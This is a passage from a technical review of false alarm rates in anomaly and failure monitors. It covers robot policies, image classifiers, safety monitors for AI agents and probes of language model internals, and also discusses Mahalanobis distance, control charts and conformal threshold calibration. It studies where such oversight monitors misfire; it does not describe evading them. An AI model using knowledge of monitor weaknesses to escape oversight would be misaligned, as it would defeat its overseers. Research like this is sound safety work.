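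A separate result suggests that false alarms were nonetheless common. Ferreira and colleagues scored the classifier's answers on ordinary images with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. All three monitors, which cancelled suspicious answers, lowered the classifier's score. It fell from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 on German road signs, and from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64 on the animals and vehicles.

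### Robot arms

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors at the same 5% target for false alarms and measured rates that differed more than tenfold. The monitors watched two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In the main experiment, each policy attempted 481 simulated variations of ten basic tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times and π0.5 failed 55.

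These monitors predict failure, and some do not check for unusual data. An alarm counted as false if the robot would have finished the task without help, even in an unusual scene. The rates are per successful episode. The team set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on validation episodes, then measured the rate on other episodes.

- A trained monitor in the style of an earlier system called SAFE, which reads OpenVLA-OFT's internal values, had a false alarm rate of 26.5%, averaged over three runs.
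- A simple counter of how long the arm had hardly moved had rates of 7.25% on OpenVLA-OFT and 7.04% on π0.5.
- A monitor that drew eight possible actions from π0.5 at each decision and measured how much they differed had a rate of 2.3%.

The gap between 7% and 5% may be chance, since it amounts to only four or five episodes for each policy if half of the successful episodes served as test data. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the SAFE-style monitor's 26.5%, but the comparison is unfair to that monitor. It faced basic tasks it had not seen, while the simpler monitors faced new episodes of familiar tasks. The experiment does not show how the simpler monitors would do on new tasks.

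Because only 11% to 14% of episodes failed, even a 7% false alarm rate gives moderate precision. The counter caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, so about 66% of the episodes with an alarm were real failures. For π0.5, it caught 52% of failures, and about 49% of the episodes with an alarm were real failures.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The team assumed that every alarm stops the robot and resets the scene, and they counted the time for a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. From their figures for OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a failing attempt early saved the equivalent of 0.09 resets on average, because the counter usually raised its alarm more than halfway through. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the reset itself and the repeated work. The counter would therefore have been worth using only with a false alarm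 rate below 1.0%.

Even for a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. These limits would be higher for a robot that can break things, since every failure in the simulation was a harmless timeout and missing one only wasted time.

### AI agents

Monitors are also used on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. These monitors look for unsafe behaviour rather than OOD data, so an alarm was false if the agent's run was safe.

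Of the 510 alarms, 239 (47%) were on safe runs. The share ranged from 39% to 58% across the four combinations. This share is one minus the alarm precision, although the paper calls it a high false positive rate. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of safe runs that raised no alarm.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the share of alarms that were false differed greatly between two test sets. For one version of a monitor called AgentDoG, 122 of 269 alarms (45%) were false on the first test set and 213 of 2,427 (9%) on the second. For a monitor called Granite Guardian, the share fell from 58% to 26%. A larger proportion of unsafe runs in the second test set could produce such a fall without any change in the false alarm rate (the fraction of safe runs flagged), for the same reason that precision drops sharply when hazards are rare.

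Raising the threshold would not have removed many of the false alarms without also losing real ones. Among the 510 alarms, the monitors' scores separated safe runs from unsafe ones with an average AUROC of only 0.55. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to put probable false alarms first in the queue for human review. About 23 of the first 27 alarms in that queue were false, compared with 12 of the first 27 when the alarms were ranked by the monitors' scores.

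### What separates monitors that held their target

Several other recent studies set a threshold on clean data and counted alarms on different clean data. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that help schedule machine maintenance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested one that reads a language model's internal values, and *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested one that compares the text of an agent's replies. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) ran an off-the-shelf drift monitor on the traffic of a safety classifier. The table lists their results alongside some of those above.

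| Monitor | Target | Measured false alarm rate | Clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana, variational autoencoder | 5% | 4.6% of windows | Same tracks and weather |
| *ConfGuard*, final version | 5% | 2.1% to 3.4% of windows | Simulated machines of the same kind |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, action differences | 5% | 2.3% of episodes | New episodes, same tasks |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, SAFE-style | 5% | 26.5% of episodes | New tasks |
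| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* | 10% | 18.7% of test cases | Probably a different mix of cases |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* | No alarms in calibration | 7.8% and 35.9% of replies | New request templates and formats |
| *Regime-Conditional Verification* | 30% | 100% of streams | Slightly more low-confidence inputs |

The monitors that met their targets ran on clean data similar to the data used to set their thresholds. Those that missed by a wide margin mostly ran on new tasks, new formats or a different mix of inputs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) supports this interpretation, reporting a false alarm rate below the chosen level in all 148 simulated cases where the environment matched the monitor's model of it.

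Chance can also push a rate above its target in a small sample, but it is unlikely to explain the 18.7% in the table (14 alarms in 75 clean cases). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

Even a very small difference between the calibration data and live traffic can cause false alarms. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the drift monitor tracked the share of inputs on which the classifier had low confidence, which was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in live traffic without drift. Over 10,000 inputs, that is 730 low-confidence cases instead of the 610 expected from the calibration data, an excess of five standard deviations. A monitor that adds up evidence over time will eventually raise an alarm on any lasting difference, however harmless.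 The 100% in the table overstates the evidence, because all 90 test runs were versions of one stream.

Calibration also has to run the monitor the way it runs in use. The monitor in *ConfGuard* compares each new window of sensor readings with a history of the windows it has accepted. A first version set the threshold one window at a time and missed the 5% target. The monitor leaves rejected windows out of its history. After it rejects a normal window, the next normal window therefore looks less familiar and is more likely to be rejected too, which could lead to a run of false alarms.

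Setting the threshold on whole recordings, including these runs, brought the rate below 5%. The monitor was still weak when the way the machines operated changed. With a threshold set on machines that wore down smoothly, it rejected an average of 4.0% of normal windows from machines that switched between operating modes, and 6.1% in the worst repetition.

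## Why do detectors built from little data reject ordinary inputs?

A monitor built from few examples can reject too many ordinary inputs, even when they come from the same distribution as its training data, because it overfits. Its estimate of what is normal fits the training examples better than it fits new ones, so new ordinary inputs score as more unusual than the training inputs, regardless of the threshold.

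Suppose a designer builds a range check from 20 ordinary images, flagging any image darker than the darkest or brighter than the brightest of them. None of the 20 images fails the check. A 21st image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the brightness ranking of all 21, so it has a 2 in 21 chance (9.5%) of coming first or last and raising a false alarm. If the designer checks four independent properties this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. With 2,000 images instead of 20, the chance for brightness alone falls to 0.1%.

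### The Mahalanobis distance with 64 features

The Mahalanobis distance needs many more estimates than a range check. For d features, the designer has to estimate d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, a total of 2,144 numbers when d is 64.

Suppose the 64 features follow a Gaussian distribution and the designer knows the true mean and covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input then follows a chi-square distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, so it averages 64. Only 5% of ordinary inputs score above 83.7, the textbook cut-off.

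In practice, the designer estimates both from n training examples, and this raises the scores of new inputs in two ways. The estimated mean is slightly off, which multiplies the average squared distance by 1 + 1/n. The inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is also too large on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). Multiplying d by both factors gives the expected squared distance of a new ordinary input:

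E[d²(x)] = d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

For 64 features and 200 examples this is 95.5, well above the cut-off of 83.7. An average ordinary input would raise an alarm.

Errors in the estimated variances cause nearly all of these false alarms. If all 64 features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the variances estimated from 200 examples typically range from about 0.19 to 2.5, depending on the direction in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so directions with small variance get the most weight, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out. Where the estimate is 0.19, an ordinary deviation of one standard deviation adds 5.3 to the score instead of 1. Overestimates in other directions do not offset this. If one variance is estimated at 0.5 and another at 1.5, their average is correct, but the weights are 2 and 0.67, which average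 1.33 instead of 1.

To find how many inputs raise an alarm, the designer needs the whole distribution of scores. This is Hotelling's T-squared distribution, which statisticians use to monitor several measurements at once. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives the versions needed here. For a new input, the quantity

d²(x) · n(n − d) / (d(n² − 1))

follows an F distribution, a standard tabulated distribution, with d and n − d degrees of freedom. With 200 examples, the cut-off of 83.7 becomes 0.889 on this scale, and about 70% of the distribution lies above it. The false alarm rate is therefore about 70% per input instead of 5%.

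The table shows how the excess shrinks with more examples. The last column uses 104.7, the textbook cut-off for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Training examples | Average squared distance of new inputs | False alarm rate, 5% cut-off | False alarm rate, 0.1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 188.2 | over 99% | 97% |
| 200 | 95.5 | 70% | 30% |
| 300 | 82.1 | 43% | 9% |
| 500 | 73.7 | 23% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 68.5 | 12% | 0.6% |
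| 2,000 | 66.2 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | 64.0 | 5% | 0.1% |

Even with ten examples per feature, or 640 in all, the false alarm rate is about 17% at the 5% cut-off. The relative error is larger at stricter cut-offs, which rare hazards call for. With 200 examples, the rate is 14 times too high at the 5% cut-off and about 300 times too high at the 0.1% cut-off.

These figures are averages over possible training sets. They hold for any true mean and covariance, but they depend on the Gaussian assumption. Real features often have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, which would cause extra false alarms no matter how many examples the designer had.

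Checking the monitor on its own training examples does not reveal the problem. Their squared distances average d(n − 1)/n, or 63.7 for 200 examples, and only about 2% of them exceed 83.7, so a designer would think the monitor too lenient. If the designer lowered the cut-off until 5% of the training examples exceeded it, the cut-off would be about 79, and about 78% of new ordinary inputs would raise an alarm.

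The F distribution also gives the correct cut-off, about 132 for 200 examples. This restores the 5% false alarm rate, but the monitor detects fewer OOD inputs because changing the cut-off does not improve a poor covariance estimate. When OOD inputs vary like ordinary ones but have a mean shifted by 6.3 standard deviations in one direction, a monitor with the true mean and covariance and a cut-off of 83.7 detects about 89% of them. With estimates from 200 examples and a cut-off of 132, it detects about 75%.

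### Shrinking the covariance estimate

Shrinkage improves the score itself. The designer mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with a much simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)S + α · (tr(S)/d) · I

Here tr(S)/d is the average of the estimated variances, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture pulls every estimated variance towards the average. In the 64-feature example, α = 0.5 raises the smallest variance from 0.19 to about 0.6, so the weight in that direction falls from 5.3 to 1.7. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to choose the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix.

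*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) tested this on a language model that sorts chatbot messages by what the user wants. The monitor had to flag kinds of request the model had not learned. Each message had 768 features, and the model learned from five or ten examples of each kind of request.

One experiment kept the model the same and changed only the number of messages used to estimate the covariance matrix. With the threshold set each time to catch 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) messages, the monitor flagged 38% of ordinary messages when the matrix came from 60 messages and 4% when it came from about 30,000. Because the threshold is set from the OOD scores, inflating all scores equally would not change these rates. The extra false alarms therefore come from poorer separation of ordinary and OOD messages,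 which recalibration would not fix.

Talur and colleagues blame the poor result on the covariance matrix, which has no inverse when there are no more examples than features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the improvement in AUROC came by 400 messages, which are too few to make the matrix for 768 features invertible. The features probably vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions, and a few hundred messages may be enough to estimate those.

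They then tried shrinkage with α = 0.1 on four datasets. The table gives the share of ordinary messages flagged at 95% detection, averaged over 20 training samples.

| Dataset | Messages used for the covariance | Without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 66% | 16% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 57% | 30% |
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 30 | 35% | 10% |
| SNIPS | 50 | 40% | 28% |
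| ROSTD | 60 | 36% | 19% |
| ROSTD | 120 | 15% | 9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 23% | 22% |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 18% | 18% |

Shrinkage helped a great deal with up to 120 messages and hardly at all with 750 or more. Even with shrinkage, the Mahalanobis distance was not clearly better than methods that need no covariance matrix. On ROSTD with 60 messages, it flagged 19% of ordinary messages, compared with 20% for an energy score calculated from the classifier's raw outputs.

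Shrinkage can hide real anomalies because it weakens the correlations that make the Mahalanobis distance useful. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.8, an adult 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in weight has a squared distance of 22.5, far above the 95% cut-off of 6.0 for two features. The squared distance falls to 7.5 with α = 0.5. With α = 1 it falls to 4.5, which is below the cut-off, so the monitor misses this person.

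Another remedy is to leave out the directions with the least variance, as *ReMaD* (2026) does. This removes the noisiest weights, but the monitor cannot then detect an anomaly that appears only in those directions. It would miss the tall, light adult, for example, who stands out only in the low-variance direction.

### Simple detectors need fewer examples

The number of examples a detector needs depends on how much the designer tries to estimate from them. *EviRef* (2026) inspects product images for logical faults, such as a missing part, and estimates only a few simple statistics from normal images. With 20 normal images, it reached an AUROC of 91.5%, about 99% of its result with the full dataset. Five images were enough for checks on the number of parts, but checks on position needed more because normal positions vary continuously.

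Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) also got good results with little data in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Their monitor applies a simple linear formula to a robot policy's internal features. When they repeated their simulated tests with only as many episodes as they had from a real robot, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00, depending on the test.

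Neither result gives the false alarm rate at a threshold set in advance. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it would not change if every new input, ordinary or abnormal, scored 50% higher than it should. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on the real robot, their best monitor raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts at a cooking-pot task. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

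*Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) compares a simple and a flexible detector on data from a bridge in Hamburg. Both use the Mahalanobis distance to detect changes in readings from six strain sensors. Because weather affects the readings, both also estimate how the mean and covariance change with two temperatures and humidity. The simple model gives each weather variable a separate effect, while the flexible model also allows the effect of one variable to depend on another.

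The team fitted both models to seven months of readings and set each cut-off so that 0.1% of those readings exceeded it. Over the next three weeks or so, with nothing wrong with the bridge, the simple model raised 13 false alarms and the flexible one raised 65. The bridge was measured every ten minutes, so a 0.1% rate would have produced about three. The flexible model also detected fewer of the readings taken after the team placed up to 2,160 kilograms of sandbags on the bridge.

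Neumann and colleagues suggest that the weather in those three weeks included combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data. The flexible model's estimates are unstable for these combinations because it has more to learn about each one. However, the same kind of flexible model was among the better performers on a railway bridge in Belgium, so a simpler model does not always perform better.

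*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports a case where overfitting hardly mattered. The study refitted two image detectors on separate validation data rather than the training data their designers had used. Performance improved slightly on one image dataset and fell on another. Designers should therefore measure the gap between training and new inputs instead of assuming that it is large.

### Many images from few places

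Seven months of readings taken every ten minutes make about 31,000 examples, but they cover only one autumn, most of one summer and part of one winter. Consecutive readings are also nearly identical. The number of independent sources, such as runways, patients, flights or spells of weather, often matters more than the number of examples.

The effective sample size expresses this as a number. It is the number of independent examples that would estimate an average equally well. With n examples in total, m from each source, and a correlation of ρ between examples from the same source, it is

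n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on 6,410 images, but these showed only 22 runways, about 291 images each. The study does not report how strongly brightness is correlated between images of the same runway. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 44, and collecting ten times as many images of the same runways would not increase it. Even at an assumed correlation of 0.1, it would be only about 213.

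The test images showed 79 other runways. If a monitor checked each runway's average brightness against the range of the 22 training averages, a new runway from the same distribution would fall outside that range with a probability of 2/23, or 8.7%. If it checked four independent properties this way, the probability that at least one would fall outside its range would be about 30%. The actual monitor checks single images against fitted curves, so these figures do not predict its false alarm rate, but they show that a rate far above 4% can occur even when none of the new runways are unusual.

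The small number of runways may therefore explain part of the monitor's 19% rejection rate on ordinary test images, but Dario and colleagues did not test this. They could test it by fitting the monitor to 5, 10 and 22 runways in turn and counting rejections on the same test images. They put different runways in the training and validation sets because images of one runway resemble each other, and a random split would have placed near-copies in both.

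Training data from only a few sources harms a Mahalanobis detector even more. The averages of 22 runways can differ in at most 21 directions. With 64 features, that leaves 43 directions in which the covariance matrix reflects only variation among images of the same runway. A new runway that differs from the others in one of those directions would look extreme, even if the difference is normal for runways.

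Grouped data also tend to concentrate false alarms in a few groups. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a monitor for a space launcher that scores short windows of sensor data. The study notes that the usual guarantee on the false alarm rate does not apply, because windows from the same recording are not independent. The monitor wrongly flagged 9 of 60 ordinary recordings of one type (15%). Accepting all 60 would have required allowing at least 2,107 suspicious windows per recording, a limit the study calls impractically high.

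### Lessons from control charts

Factory engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A control chart plots a measurement from a production line and raises an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. If the measurements are Gaussian and the engineer knows their true mean and standard deviation, about one in 370 ordinary points (0.27%) causes a false alarm. In practice, engineers estimate the mean and standard deviation from an initial sample.

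*On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts* (Quesenberry, 1992) showed that 20 to 30 samples of five measurements each, the usual recommendation at the time, are too few to set a control chart's limits. With 30 samples, the false alarm rate is 0.378% per point, 40% higher than intended.

The average wait for a false alarm also rose in Quesenberry's simulations, from 370 points to 403. The average false alarm rate and the average wait can rise together because each chart has its own limits. Suppose half of all charts have limits that are too tight and raise a false alarm every 100 points on average, while the other half have limits that are too wide and raise one every 1,000. The average rate is 0.55%, or one alarm per 182 points, but the average wait is 550 points. Neither average describes the single chart an engineer has, whose limits stay too tight or too wide until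 someone estimates them again.

Published recommendations depend on the type of chart:

- For charts of single measurements, Quesenberry advised at least 300 initial measurements to avoid too many early false alarms, and found that about 2,000 were needed to match a chart with known limits.
- For a chart of several correlated measurements, *Multivariate Control Charts* advises more than the 25 initial samples it recommends for one measurement.
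- For a cumulative-sum chart designed for short production runs, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 initial samples. With 25, the average wait for a false alarm was roughly 24 to 31 points, depending on the initial sample, instead of the intended 30.

Two thousand measurements are enough for a chart that monitors one quantity, but a Mahalanobis detector built from 2,000 examples with 64 features each has a false alarm rate of 8% instead of the intended 5%.

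When engineers can't collect more data, they can widen the limits. Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon (2005), in *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated*, give corrected limits for charts that use Hotelling's distribution. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does the same for a chart of variability, choosing limits that keep the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 points at 25%. Wider limits delay detection of real changes. The correction was small with 50 or more initial samples, so the delay is long only when data are very scarce.

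Leaving the limits alone may also result in poor detection. Jones, Champ and Rigdon, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating a chart's parameters can make false alarms much more frequent and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, add that manufacturers often treat such estimates as fixed when they make later decisions.

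Monitors of AI agents show the same difference between the average and the individual case. *E-valuator* (2025) fits its score on one part of the data and sets its threshold on another, so the threshold can allow for distortions in the score. In a test on mathematics problems, the average false alarm rate stayed within its target even when the two parts together held only 100 of the 5,000 recorded attempts. But with so little data, both the false alarm rate and the detection rate varied more between repetitions.

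## How many clean examples does it take to set an alarm threshold?

A designer who wants a false alarm rate of 5% needs at least 19 clean examples to set the threshold. With only 19, the true rate has about a one-in-seven chance of being above 10%. With about a thousand, the rate will probably lie between 4% and 6%. These figures apply to any score, provided that the examples are independent and resemble the ordinary data the monitor will see in use.

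### Setting the threshold by rank

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the ranks of the scores in a calibration set. The designer does not have to assume that the scores follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Score n clean examples that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the target false alarm rate α and round down, which gives ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.
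4. Use the ℓ-th highest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new input scores higher.

With 99 examples and a 5% target, ℓ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so its chance of raising a false alarm is 5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value for each new input x:

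p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. If two of the 99 calibration examples score higher than x, then p(x) is 3/100, which is below the 5% target, so the monitor raises an alarm.

This method also corrects for scores that run too high on new data, as they do in a Mahalanobis detector built from few examples. The calibration examples are also new to the detector, so their scores are just as inflated, and the threshold rises to match. But calibration does not improve the score, and the examples held back for it can't be used to build the detector.

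### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. If a thousand teams each collected 99 examples and used them to set a threshold, their false alarm rates would average 5%, but an unlucky team's rate would stay too high until it recalibrated. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "bad calibration" for such unlucky sets. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, object that the average doesn't help someone with a single calibration set.

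Statisticians know exactly how much the rate varies between sets. The true false alarm rate of a threshold is the share of all ordinary inputs that score above it. For each calibration example, consider the share of ordinary inputs that score higher than that example. If scores vary continuously, these n shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the ℓ-th highest score, so its false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of those numbers, which follows a known distribution:

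true false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1). Reehorst and Schniter credit the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk.

With 19 examples and a 5% target, ℓ is 1 and the threshold is the highest score. The actual false alarm rate exceeds p only if none of the 19 examples came from the most unusual fraction p of ordinary data, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁹. For p = 14.6% this probability is 5%, so one calibration set in 20 gives a false alarm rate above 14.6%.

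The table shows how the range of actual false alarm rates narrows around a 5% target as the set of clean examples grows. Each range covers the middle 90% of sets of that size.

| Clean examples | Threshold | True false alarm rate for 90% of sets | Chance of a true rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 0.3% to 14.6% | 14% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 2.0% to 9.0% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 3.9% to 6.2% | Negligible |
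| 9,999 | 500th highest | 4.6% to 5.4% | Negligible |

Lower false-alarm targets need more clean examples. As Bates and colleagues point out, the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the target α, is roughly 1/√(nα) for n examples. With 999 examples and a 5% target, that is about 14%. The same relative precision takes 50,000 examples at a target of 0.1%, and five million at 1 in 100,000, which is about one false alarm an hour for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

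Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta result on photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold targeting a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution, which puts about 95% of them between 9.4% and 10.6%. All the images came from the same collection, so the test confirms the Beta result but does not show how well a threshold would work on data from other sources.

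An unlucky calibration set can raise the false alarm rate even more when a monitor tests whole batches. Fisher's method, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a batch and raises an alarm if the total is too extreme. If the calibration set happens to contain too few high scores, the p-values of all ordinary inputs tend to be too low, and adding their logarithms compounds the error. Bates and colleagues calculated that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times larger, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per batch becomes 20.5% on average, and about 72% or higher for one calibration set in ten. They also give a corrected cut-off that brings the average back to 5%.

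### Very low targets

With n clean examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target false-alarm rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. That is 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

A robotics team with five clean runs therefore cannot set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, which takes at least nine runs. With five, ℓ rounds down to zero, and a monitor that followed the rule would never raise an alarm. If the team used the highest of its five scores as the threshold anyway, the monitor would raise false alarms on an average of 16.7% of clean runs, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 45%.

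Tests of a finished monitor have a similar limit. Suppose a monitor with a true false alarm rate of p raises no alarms in n independent clean trials. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor raises no alarms in n clean trials, the designer can be 95% confident only that its true false alarm rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, thirty clean runs without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 10% per run.

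Showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent clean inputs without an alarm, or about 4.7 million if one false alarm occurs during the test. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they aren't independent. Those 28 hours amount to about 83 trips of 20 minutes. If none of the trips has a false alarm, the designer can conclude only that fewer than about 3.6% of trips would have one.

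A designer can set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of one in a million from far less data by fitting a curve to the scores, as Stocco and Calzana did with a gamma distribution for their driving monitor. But a thousand scores give almost no information about the curve's shape in the extreme tail, where only one input in a million falls. Two curves that fit the thousand scores equally well can give very different thresholds, and only much more data could show which is right.

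### A threshold for the set in hand

A designer who wants more than an average guarantee can choose a stricter threshold, so that the true false alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set. Reehorst and Schniter do this by lowering ℓ until at most a fraction δ of the Beta distribution's probability lies above α.

The next table applies this to a 5% target with δ = 10%. The last column assumes that ordinary scores are Gaussian and that OOD scores have the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. A threshold with a false alarm rate of exactly 5% would then detect 64% of OOD inputs.

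| Clean examples | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold | Average false alarm rate | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th highest | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 48% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 41st highest | 4.1% | 60% |
| 9,999 | 500th highest | 472nd highest | 4.7% | 63% |

The correction reduces detections by a quarter with 99 examples and by very little with 9,999. With 19 examples, no threshold can meet the requirement, because even a threshold at the highest score gives a false alarm rate above 5% for 38% of calibration sets. Meeting the requirement takes at least 45 examples, or 59 for δ = 5%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same Beta distribution to calculate the calibration set size needed for a chosen confidence level.

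Bates and colleagues developed a correction that holds for every threshold at once, so the designer can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. The correction is proportionally larger at strict thresholds. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, it raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value, 0.1%, to about 0.46%.

They tested this correction on several public datasets, with up to 2,000 calibration examples. They aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false, at or below 20%. In each test set, 10% of the cases were outliers. The table gives four of the results. For each figure in the "unlucky set" columns, one calibration set in ten led to a higher share of false alarms.

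| Dataset | Outliers detected, uncorrected | Outliers detected, corrected | False share for an unlucky set, uncorrected | False share for an unlucky set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |

Where outliers were easy to detect, the correction removed almost no detections. On the digits, it removed more than three-quarters of the detections and lowered the share that were false, for an unlucky set of clean examples, from 26.6% to 17.3%. This difference is probably because the procedure uses a stricter threshold when it finds fewer outliers, and the correction is largest at strict thresholds. For the digits, a designer might reasonably prefer to accept the risk of an unlucky set.

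A monitor that combines several scores needs even more calibration data. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a p-value for each score and raise an alarm if any of them is low enough. To keep the total false alarm rate at its target for the particular calibration set used, they apply a much stricter cut-off to each score. With five scores, a 10% target and their conservative setting, one score can raise an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.44%. A p-value that low requires at least 228 calibration examples, and the guarantee can require more. A less conservative setting improves detection but needs a larger calibration set.

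None of these methods guarantees a detection rate. As Magesh and colleagues explain, such a guarantee would require knowing something about the OOD data in advance. Calibration uses only clean examples, so a useless score can meet its false alarm target and still detect almost nothing.

### When calibration data differ from data in use

All these results assume that the calibration examples and the ordinary inputs during deployment are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. Without it, a new ordinary input may be more likely to rank near the top than anywhere else.

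The assumption fails when conditions change after calibration. The SAFE-style robot monitor had a false alarm rate of 26.5% against a 5% target when it faced tasks that were missing from its calibration data. More examples of the old tasks would have made the threshold more precise only for those tasks.

If the mix of conditions changes but the conditions themselves do not, the designer can reweight the calibration scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes and the rest show day scenes, but 40% of the images in use will show night scenes. Each night score then gets a weight of 4 and each day score a weight of 2/3. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives guarantees for a single calibration set under this kind of shift. Reweighting makes the threshold less precise, because the 100 night images now carry 40% of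 the weight. The 1,000 images are worth about 500 equally weighted ones. The designer also has to know the new mix, and reweighting cannot make up for a condition missing from the calibration set.

Exchangeability also fails when many examples come from one recording. Suppose a calibration set has 100 frames from each of ten flights and, for simplicity, all frames of a flight get the same score. For a 5% false alarm target, the threshold is the 50th-highest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the highest-scoring flight. A new ordinary flight has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, and every frame of such a flight raises a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is 9.1% per frame instead of 5%.

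A designer can avoid this by treating each recording as one example. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) does so for a filter that overrides a robot's dangerous actions. The filter uses a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action in a compressed (latent) form. Several smaller networks make the same prediction, and their disagreement is the OOD score. Single steps of a trajectory, the record of one attempt, are not exchangeable because each depends on the steps before it, but whole trajectories can be if the team collects them independently and under the same conditions.

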